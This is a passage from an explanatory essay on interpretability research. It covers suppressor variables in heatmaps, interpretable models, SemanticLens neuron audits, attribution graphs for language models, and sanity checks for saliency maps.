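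$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad y = z$$

By itself, the second feature is useless for predicting the label. But subtracting it from the first removes the noise ($x_1 - x_2 = z$), so the best model has weights 1 and −1 and never makes a mistake. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

In a photograph of skin, the darkness of a mole depends on both the mole and the lighting. If the darkness of the healthy skin beside it depends only on the lighting, a good skin cancer classifier compares the two, and a faithful heatmap marks the healthy skin as well as the mole. A dermatologist could easily conclude that the model relies on irrelevant skin and reject the model, or conclude that healthy skin holds some undiscovered evidence of cancer.

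The numbers on such a map can look perverse. For example, suppose a model subtracts the second feature from the first, and we apply gradient times input to two cases that both have the label 1. With noise of 3, the features are (4, 3) and the attributions are (4, −3), so the second feature looks like strong evidence against the label. With noise of −3, the features are (−2, −3) and the attributions are (−2, 3), so the second feature looks like the only evidence in favour of the label, even though the model did the same subtraction.

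Suppressors can also get large weights. In the more general version that Wilming and colleagues analyse, the weight on $x_2$ relative to that on $x_1$ is $-c\,s_1/s_2$, where *c* is the correlation between the noise in the two features and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their noise levels. If the correlation is 0.5 and the first feature is four times as noisy as the second, the uninformative feature's weight is twice as large in magnitude as the informative one's.

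*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists the methods that give importance to suppressors, including the gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. Many popular methods also performed poorly on the benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) when suppressors were present. Removing the marked feature and measuring the increase in error doesn't detect this problem. Without the suppressor $x_2$, the model outputs $z + \eta$ and its errors grow, so the test also rates $x_2$ as important.

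Such a test, though, edits the picture without changing the scene. Darkening only the healthy skin in an editing program changes the score, but dimming the room darkens both patches together and leaves the score the same. Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a feature when its output is independent of that feature. The same doubt arises for protected attributes. The weight a hiring model puts on sex might make its scores depend on sex, or it might subtract the influence of sex from some other feature, and the attribution alone doesn't reveal which.

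Much of this dispute depends on what a reader wants to learn from the map. Haufe and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. Someone who asks which inputs the model depends on can answer that the map correctly included $x_2$. That dependence matters for validation because the subtraction works only while the two patches have the same lighting. If a clinic's lamp lit the mole and the surrounding skin differently, subtracting would add noise instead of removing it.

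One remedy is the Pattern method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example it gives (1, 0), correctly indicating that $x_2$ is not a sign of the label. But it would also hide the weakness that appears under the new lamp. An auditor needs both the attribution and some knowledge of how the data arose, and heatmap methods normally supply only the attribution.

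### Models that people can read

Rudin argues more broadly that in high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining opaque models and build *interpretable* ones, whose form is constrained so that people can follow the actual computation. Examples include a short list of rules or a sum of a few points. Rudin writes that after-the-fact explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user doesn't know which ones.

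Even if an explanation reproduced every output of a model, that would not be enough to show that it follows the model's calculation. Rudin's example is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. However, race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could produce the same result. Rudin would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions and reserve the word "explanation" for something that follows the original calculation.

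This argument fits substitute models such as LIME better than it fits a gradient, which gives the exact slope at one point and nothing else. Holm objects that being simplified doesn't disqualify an explanation. The ideal gas law describes no real gas exactly, but it still explains how gases behave. However, physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, whereas a heatmap comes with no statement of where it stops applying. Holm accepts that explanations of AI don't yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

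Rudin also disputes the claim that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while an algorithm called CORELS produced a short rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms. Rudin suspects that this is common, because many data sets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy, and at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin presents this as a reason to look for a simple model, but finding the best short rule list is a difficult computational problem, and many organisations have nobody trained to do it.

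The evidence also comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, like ages and prior offences. For photographs, Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages and that nobody has clearly defined interpretability. Rudin proposes adding a prototype layer to the network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network measures how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows, then adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they derive from.

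The prototypes and similarities are part of the computation, unlike a heatmap of an ordinary network. But ordinary convolutional layers still produce the features being compared. A user can see that the network scored two throats as similar, but not whether it used colour, texture or lighting to do so.

Suppressors are a problem here as well. The model $x_1 - x_2$ is very simple, yet its weights mislead in the same way as its heatmap. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a linear model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose, though they grant that a model with few features has fewer to investigate.

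Rudin also concedes that explanations can reveal some faults. In one study, a network that read chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this. That is close to the argument for using heatmaps to find faults, and it is hard to reconcile with banning them where no interpretable model exists. Rudin's policy proposals are more modest than such a ban. They would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) compares explanation, testing and interpretability by design for medical models, and also finds interpretability by design the most promising.

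### Relying on tests

Holm reports that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would justify the use of an opaque model by rigorous testing on many distinct populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't bear a disproportionate share of the errors. They call this validation, which is narrower than gathering evidence about a model's reasons. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism decades of research have not uncovered, because randomised trials show that the drugs work. On this view, an explanation of a single prediction adds little except a feeling of understanding. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call that feeling "ersatz understanding".

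According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues reject explanations as a guide to individual patients but think they can be useful for examining a model's behaviour in aggregate. On this reading, their position allows a developer to inspect a thousand heatmaps for a recurring artefact.

Testing networks on data from new sources has a good record of catching faults that make them unfit for wider use, and it doesn't require heatmaps. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), a network's AUC was 0.96 on images from the same sources as its training data and 0.63 on images from an unseen source. Most of the earlier studies that the paper lists had not tested on an unseen source. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) likewise found that networks trained to detect pneumonia did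 not consistently perform well at other hospitals.

However, outside data can't expose a shortcut that works there too, and patient sex was not the only candidate in the COVID-19 study. DeGrave and colleagues also found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. Networks could recognise the direction from which an X-ray had been taken, and this ability carried over between the datasets. A shortcut that works everywhere can still do harm. A network that relied on sex, for example, could do well on average while missing more of the women who have the disease. Breaking the results down by sex would reveal this if someone thought to do so, but patient positioning is harder to think of.

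Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can demand both. They add that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated, so it would help to discard implausible models before a trial begins. That would save money, but it depends on people judging correctly which heatmaps are implausible, and the skin example shows how a sound model could fail that inspection. Clinics are using heatmaps for quality assurance anyway, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, which also reports a study in which the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities on X-rays. A clinic would want to know whether poor localization means that the map is unfaithful or that the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

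The comparison with drugs is weak because a pill has the same chemistry in every hospital, while a classifier receives images that vary with the scanner, the software and the habits of the staff. Rudin notes that new X-ray equipment alone can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. A hospital that relied on testing would have to retest the model after each such change, and without some account of what information the model uses, it would have little idea which changes required a new test.

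## The view that validation requires examining a model's components

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, argue that neural networks, like aeroplanes, need validation based on knowledge of what each component does. Engineers who replace a part of an aeroplane know what it does and which other parts depend on it, so they know what to check afterwards. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German research institute where the team works, used the Airbus A340-600 as a comparison when it announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Engineers must understand and document the function and reliability of each of that aircraft's more than four million parts. Nobody has such documentation for a network's neurons, because training doesn't produce any.

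Lapuschkin and Samek, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the horse study. They still use heatmaps, but only as one input. They object that inspecting predictions one at a time takes too much effort, and that testing only for concepts someone already expects leaves the rest of the network unexamined.

### Sending relevance through chosen components

A heatmap of a ship shows where the network responded, but not to what. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, tries to close this gap by drawing a separate heatmap for each component. It sends relevance backwards from the score as LRP does, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of a chosen set of neurons, $\theta$, and sets the rest to zero:

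$$R_i(\theta) = \sum_{j \in \theta} \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

As before, $z_{ij}$ is what neuron *i* contributed to neuron *j*. In a convolutional network the set is often a single channel, meaning the neurons that produce one feature map. Each heatmap takes one backward pass, and the heatmaps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map.

CRP pairs each channel with the images that activate it most strongly, or in which it is most relevant. For the ship, one map might come with pictures of windows and another with pictures of white walls. The map shows where the network detected a feature, and the pictures suggest what that feature is.

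Suppose, for example, that one hidden neuron in a small network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, another passes on $x_2$, and the output adds the two, which gives the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when both are positive. At the input (2, 1), each neuron outputs 1, so the network outputs 2. LRP gives the attribution (2, 0), the same as for a network that copies $x_1$. CRP splits this into (2, −1) through the first neuron and (0, 1) through the second. The attribution through the first neuron shows that the network subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$, which a copying network doesn't do. Someone who then looked up that neuron's ReLU could work out what happens when $x_2$ is larger, without testing any such input.

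CRP inherits LRP's assumptions, so any error in how LRP divides relevance carries over. Achtibat and colleagues also suggest treating each channel as a single concept for simplicity, which is wrong for many channels.

### How SemanticLens describes a neuron

The last convolutional layer of ResNet50v2, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 channels, and Dreyer and colleagues count each one as a neuron. SemanticLens automates the search for what each neuron responds to by running a data set through the network and keeping the images that activate the neuron most. The researchers prefer real images to synthetic ones, which may look unlike anything in the training data. Because a neuron may respond to only a small part of an image, the method computes a CRP heatmap for that neuron and crops the image to exclude areas with less than 1% of the highest relevance.

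A second model then converts the crops into vectors. The usual choice is CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a palm tree lies close to the words "palm tree". SemanticLens averages the vectors:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} F(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of crops for neuron *k* and *F* is the CLIP model. Averaging reduces the influence of whatever else is in the crops. On ImageNet, about 30 crops are enough for the average to stabilize.

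A user can now search the neurons with words. Closeness, *s*, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (cosine similarity), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Because any text will match a neuron to some extent, SemanticLens subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty phrase from its similarity to the text. It gives each neuron the best-fitting label from a list, or no label if nothing fits clearly better than the empty phrase.

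For an audit, the user writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones. A neuron's valid score is

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v \in V_{\text{valid}}} \big[\, s(v, \vartheta_k) - s(v_0, \vartheta_k) \,\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the vector of the empty phrase, and the spurious score uses the other list in the same way. CRP then measures how much each neuron contributed to predictions of the class under examination. Ideally, every neuron that contributes has a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. If neither score is positive, a person should inspect the neuron. Fraunhofer HHI describes the method as working without human intervention, which is true of the labelling, but people still have to write the lists and examine the neurons that match nothing on them.

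### Audits of an ox detector and a melanoma detector

That last step helped when the team examined how ResNet50v2 recognises oxen. Several relevant neurons matched no label on the first list, and their example images showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three appear with oxen in ImageNet, where some photographs show farmers ploughing. The researchers added these concepts to the spurious list, along with others such as carts, and found that the network relied on them as well as on curved horns and rough fur.

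The researchers tested this finding with generated pictures that contained the suspicious features but no ox. When the pictures had only one such feature, the network's "ox" score separated them clearly from real ox photographs, with an AUC above 0.98. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

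A comparison with another network, VGG-16, gives stronger evidence. Both networks had relevant neurons for carts and savannas, but only ResNet50v2 had one for palm trees. If these descriptions are right, replacing the savanna in a generated scene with palm trees should affect ResNet50v2 more than VGG-16, and it did. The descriptions correctly predicted how the two networks would differ on new images, and a claim about a mechanism needs this kind of successful prediction.

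The team then audited 26 more classes and found relevant spurious or background features in every one, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for oxen because it consists of labels and relevance scores.

For the medical audit, the team examined a VGG-16 that distinguished melanoma from other skin lesions. The data came from the ISIC 2019 challenge, a collection of 25,331 close-up skin images. The team used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions and averaged 20 crops per neuron. They based the valid list largely on the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. For the spurious list, they chose artefacts reported in earlier studies, including rulers, plasters, hairs and reddened skin.

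Some neurons responded to recognised signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to red skin and blue plasters and contributed strongly to the answer "other". A neuron that responded to measuring scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

The researchers tried two repairs. First, they removed the neurons with spurious labels, 40 of the 512 in the layer they examined. Second, they deleted training images with artefacts, added artificial artefacts to the remaining images at random, and retrained the network. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean test images, and accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

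The team tested the repairs by adding artefacts to the clean test images. Removing the 40 neurons had made the network only slightly less sensitive to the artefacts, and a red tint still reduced its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made it much less sensitive.

This result counts against the aeroplane comparison, since removing the parts labelled "red skin" should have left redness with little effect. Other neurons, with acceptable labels or none, probably responded to redness too. The test was an imperfect measure of the shortcut, because the tint covered the lesion as well as the skin around it, and the retrained network had already been trained on artificial artefacts. The developers could still use the audit to identify which artefacts to address and to find the training images that contained them, but they couldn't use it to predict what would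 happen when they removed a part.

### How reliable the labels are

Dreyer and colleagues tested their labels by generating 40 images of each concept and measuring a neuron's average response to them. A label scores 1 if its images activate the neuron more than the images for any other label on the list, and 0 if they activate it least. The table compares SemanticLens with random labels and with CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method. Broden is a collection of images labelled for objects, parts, colours and textures.

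| Neurons and label list | Random labels | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101v2, last layer, ImageNet | 0.056 | 0.736 | 0.774 |
| ResNet50v2, last layer, Broden | 0.086 | 0.490 | 0.448 |
| VGG-16, last layer, Broden | 0.196 | 0.493 | 0.394 |
| ResNet50v2, first block, Broden | 0.505 | 0.565 | 0.534 |

In the last layers, the labels are much better than chance but often far from the best available. In the first block, they are barely better than random labels, perhaps because the list doesn't suit neurons that respond to simple patterns. An audit of only the last layer leaves out much of the computation, but labels for the early layers would add little.

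The scores also depend on the embedding model. Averaged over five networks and three label lists, SemanticLens scored 0.542 with one version of CLIP and 0.491 with another. With the first version, changing only the wording of the text prompts moved the score between 0.497 and 0.542. The SemanticLens paper acknowledges that a biased embedding model could distort an audit, and that some specialised fields have no suitable model.

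Some neurons have no single correct label. In a less extensively trained ResNet50, one neuron helped detect both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat. Another helped detect burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers, which share a spotted texture. Averaging such a neuron's example images can produce a vector that represents neither meaning well.

Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and the ImageNet VGG-16 has several. The melanoma detector had the same basic design, but the team trained it with a penalty on neuron activity, which in other experiments generally made neurons easier to interpret. A hospital auditing a network that someone else built can't assume it was trained this way.

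### Attribution graphs for language models

Even perfect labels for a network's components would not show how they work together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research that tries to explain networks' internal computations (mechanistic interpretability), gives this as the main reason for studying circuits, which are graphs of components and the causal connections between them. The most detailed circuits so far come from language models, where polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are also a major obstacle. One likely cause is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept across many neurons.

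In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic deal with this by studying a substitute for the model. Anthropic had released the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. Such a model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its other main layers, called MLPs, use ordinary neurons to process the information at each token.

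The team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. It has up to 30 million units, called features, but a training penalty keeps all but a few hundred inactive at any token. People can usually describe a feature more easily than a neuron. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team left out prompts that the original answered wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

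To study one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as constant error terms. The result now matches the original model's output exactly, but only because the error terms force it to, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the output in the same way. The researchers then draw an *attribution graph*, in which the connection from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

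$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active *s* is and $w_{s \to t}$ is how sensitive *t*'s input is to it. This is gradient times input again, applied between two internal features instead of from a pixel to a score. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the behaviour explained, and the researchers then group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed a route from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". It also showed a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

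They tested this account by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because the account predicted a specific new answer and not just that the old one would become less likely.

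Other predictions were less exact. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path computing the last digit and others estimating the size of the total. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

### How often the graphs succeed

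Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they write that even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor can't choose only the prompts that produce clear graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well a feature's influence in the graph predicted how much removing it would change later features. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful guide to which connections matter. But predictions became much worse many layers after a change, because errors accumulated. The case studies also tested the graphs only coarsely, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported results for the layer where the change had the greatest effect.

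Fixing the attention patterns causes a different kind of failure. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". In another case, the graph for a disguised request to write malware consisted almost entirely of error terms at the disguised words, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

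Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds them to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* does not use a replacement model at all. Its method, ACC++, uses a single run of the original model to trace the signals that make it attend to a particular token, which removes the worry that a replacement computes its answer differently.

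Researchers have also extended the graphs to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes images and text as input, though human experts must still extract the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in an image generator. In all six of its comparisons, transcoders balanced accuracy and sparsity as well as or slightly better than sparse autoencoders, an older way of finding features that doesn't support tracing through MLPs.

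More people can now check such results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making the graphs, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another for training the transcoders. Researchers from five organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. Three of them, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath, write there that understanding AI models is more like biology than engineering, because nobody programmed the mechanisms. This comparison fits the evidence better than the aeroplane does, because researchers can't look up what a component is for, as an engineer can with a part. They have to infer what it does and test the inference by experiment, as biologists do with organs.

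### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Experiments may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits in a network could each reproduce its behaviour with no error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also scored perfectly on a test that changes a network's internal activations and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

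Suppose a classifier outputs "horse" whenever either of two neurons is active, one for horses and one for copyright tags. If every available photograph contains both a horse and a tag, or neither, then either neuron alone reproduces all the classifier's outputs. A researcher who found the horse circuit and stopped there would approve a classifier that also labels a tagged sports car "horse". Switching off the horse neuron would reveal the problem, because the classifier would still output "horse". An auditor therefore needs to check both whether a circuit is sufficient to produce a behaviour and whether the behaviour disappears without it.

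This ambiguity is harmless where the explanations agree on every input the model will receive. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also cites a proposal that explanations should meet several complementary criteria, which would rule out some candidates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that circuits are only one way to model a mechanism. In the 1990s, for example, researchers modeled some sequence-processing networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

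### Inactive components and single inputs

A component can be important because it is inactive. A network can compute the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, where the neuron that compares them outputs zero whenever $x_1$ is larger. If $x_1$ is larger in every test input, no test image activates that neuron, and it receives no relevance. CRP then gives the same result as for a network that copies $x_1$, and SemanticLens has no images with which to describe the neuron that distinguishes the two networks.

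The Anthropic researchers ran into this problem when studying Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has features that make it more likely to decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph shows only active features by default, so the suppressed ones don't appear. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

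Reading the connections directly would avoid the dependence on particular inputs. In the two-number network, one can easily see the comparison in the weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried reading the connections between transcoder features, but many strong connections linked features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. When they restricted the analysis to features active on the 10,000 possible additions of two numbers below 100, most connections made sense. Outside such narrow areas, they found the connections mostly hard to understand.

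Researchers therefore still rely largely on explanations of single inputs, which raises the same problem of generalization as heatmaps do. In its audits, SemanticLens rates a neuron by its highest relevance on any test image, so a neuron can look important because of one unusual photograph. Graphs can also vary from prompt to prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were active before the second line began, and suppressing them changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features or the model had not planned ahead.

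## Whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned

Some heatmaps barely reflect the network they came from, although most of the arguments so far depend on the assumption that they do. If a method produces nearly the same heatmap for a trained network and for one with random weights, the heatmap can't be evidence that the trained network learned anything, let alone something sound.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests, which they proposed as minimum requirements for relying on a method.

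### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test starts with a trained network and its heatmap for an image. The researchers replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and redraw the heatmap for the same image and class. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until they have replaced all the learned weights. In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in the others.

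For the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and train a new network until its answers match the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The network can only do this by memorizing, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

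They used several measures of how similar two maps were. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it once keeping the signs of the attributions and once using absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, contrast and pattern of the two maps patch by patch. The networks included Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and smaller ones for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

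Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also stayed almost the same. Shuffling the labels visibly changed the Guided Backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

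Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers randomized several blocks of Inception v3, both methods' maps still showed the outline of a bird, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. When a white digit is on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so it gets zero attribution whatever the weights are. The stroke pixels usually get some attribution, and the weights determine how much each one gets and whether it counts for or against the class. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying the same image by unrelated random vectors, and the image's structure dominated the products, especially when most pixels were zero.

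In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients. The resulting maps looked random once the top three layers were randomized, and their SSIM was about half that of the usual version. In a text classifier, Integrated Gradients was sensitive to the weights even with the multiplication. A language model represents each word by many numbers, and their positive and negative attributions can cancel when added up to get one value per word.

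Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already objected to an earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In their reply, *A Note about* (2018), they argued that their method passes if the comparison keeps the signs. The later results support them on this point. But many published heatmaps show only brightness, so they hide the signs, which changed most when the weights changed.

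### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a simple image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no network and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An edge map of a bird outlines the bird, so it looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird".

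A very small network shows how edges can get into a heatmap without any learning. It slides one 3 by 3 filter *w* over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel *p* away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d \, a_{p+d}$$

Here *d* is a cell's position relative to the centre of the filter, the sum covers all nine cells, and *a* is 1 at positions where the ReLU lets the signal through and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, such as clear sky, *a* has the same value everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, *a* varies, so the gradient does too. The outline therefore appears for almost any filter, including a random one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they didn't prove it.

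*When Explanations Lie* (2019) traces the insensitivity of many methods, including Guided Backpropagation, to the way they alter the backward pass, which can make the result converge to the same pattern whatever output it started from. Methods that use the true gradient, or that only observe the model's outputs, don't converge in this way. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably, as representations of the input information the network uses rather than scores for individual pixels. On that interpretation, a map could be accurate without showing which pixels counted towards the answer, which is what someone validating a classifier wants to know.

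### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that heatmaps of a trained network and a random one could look alike even if the method that produced them has no flaw. A trained digit classifier's output should depend on the digit, and a random network's output also depends mostly on the digit because there is nothing else in the picture. Faithful maps of the two networks could therefore be similar. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the objection also applies to ImageNet, since its photographs tend to show one centred object.

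The same doubt applies to the test with shuffled labels. A network that has memorized an arbitrary label for each picture of a digit can still tell the pictures apart only by their strokes, so a faithful heatmap might well highlight the strokes.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which the trained and the random network should differ. For one task, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps of an intact digit for this network and a random one. For another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, if any. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient each marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

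They also placed small ImageNet photographs in pairs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a chosen group of five classes. Its accuracy was about 77%. Both methods marked only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random one. On these tasks, then, the randomization test did not favor the gradient over Guided Backpropagation.

The evidence covers only two methods and consists of a few example maps that the reader judges by eye. It is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. But it doesn't help someone validating an ordinary classifier on photographs of single objects, because there Guided Backpropagation still produces much the same map whether or not training succeeded.

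### Noise and the layers that keep working

Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomization test, yet they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in tests that occlude the highlighted regions. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tried to explain this conflict in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped to develop LRP and so have a stake in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and readers can check them.

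The first argument concerns noise. SSIM multiplies a term for the averages of two patches, *A* and *B*, by this one:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. The term equals 1 for identical patches and is close to 0 for patches of unrelated random noise, because their covariance is about 0. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so some of their good results on the test may come from noise, which the similarity score doesn't distinguish from real dependence on the network.

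The second argument is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its response intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful heatmap should show the lake as irrelevant in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards, the lake, the skin and the grass stayed irrelevant in its LRP maps, while hats, faces and the outline of a fish still stood out.

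Strong signals also tend to stay strong when they pass through a randomized layer. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into such a layer, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. The paper's theorem implies that the second group's total contribution to a neuron in that layer exceeds a positive contribution from the first in at most about 3% of random draws.

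Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the team randomized one layer near the top of ResNet-34, one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Their LRP maps hardly changed, which is what we should expect of faithful maps in that case.

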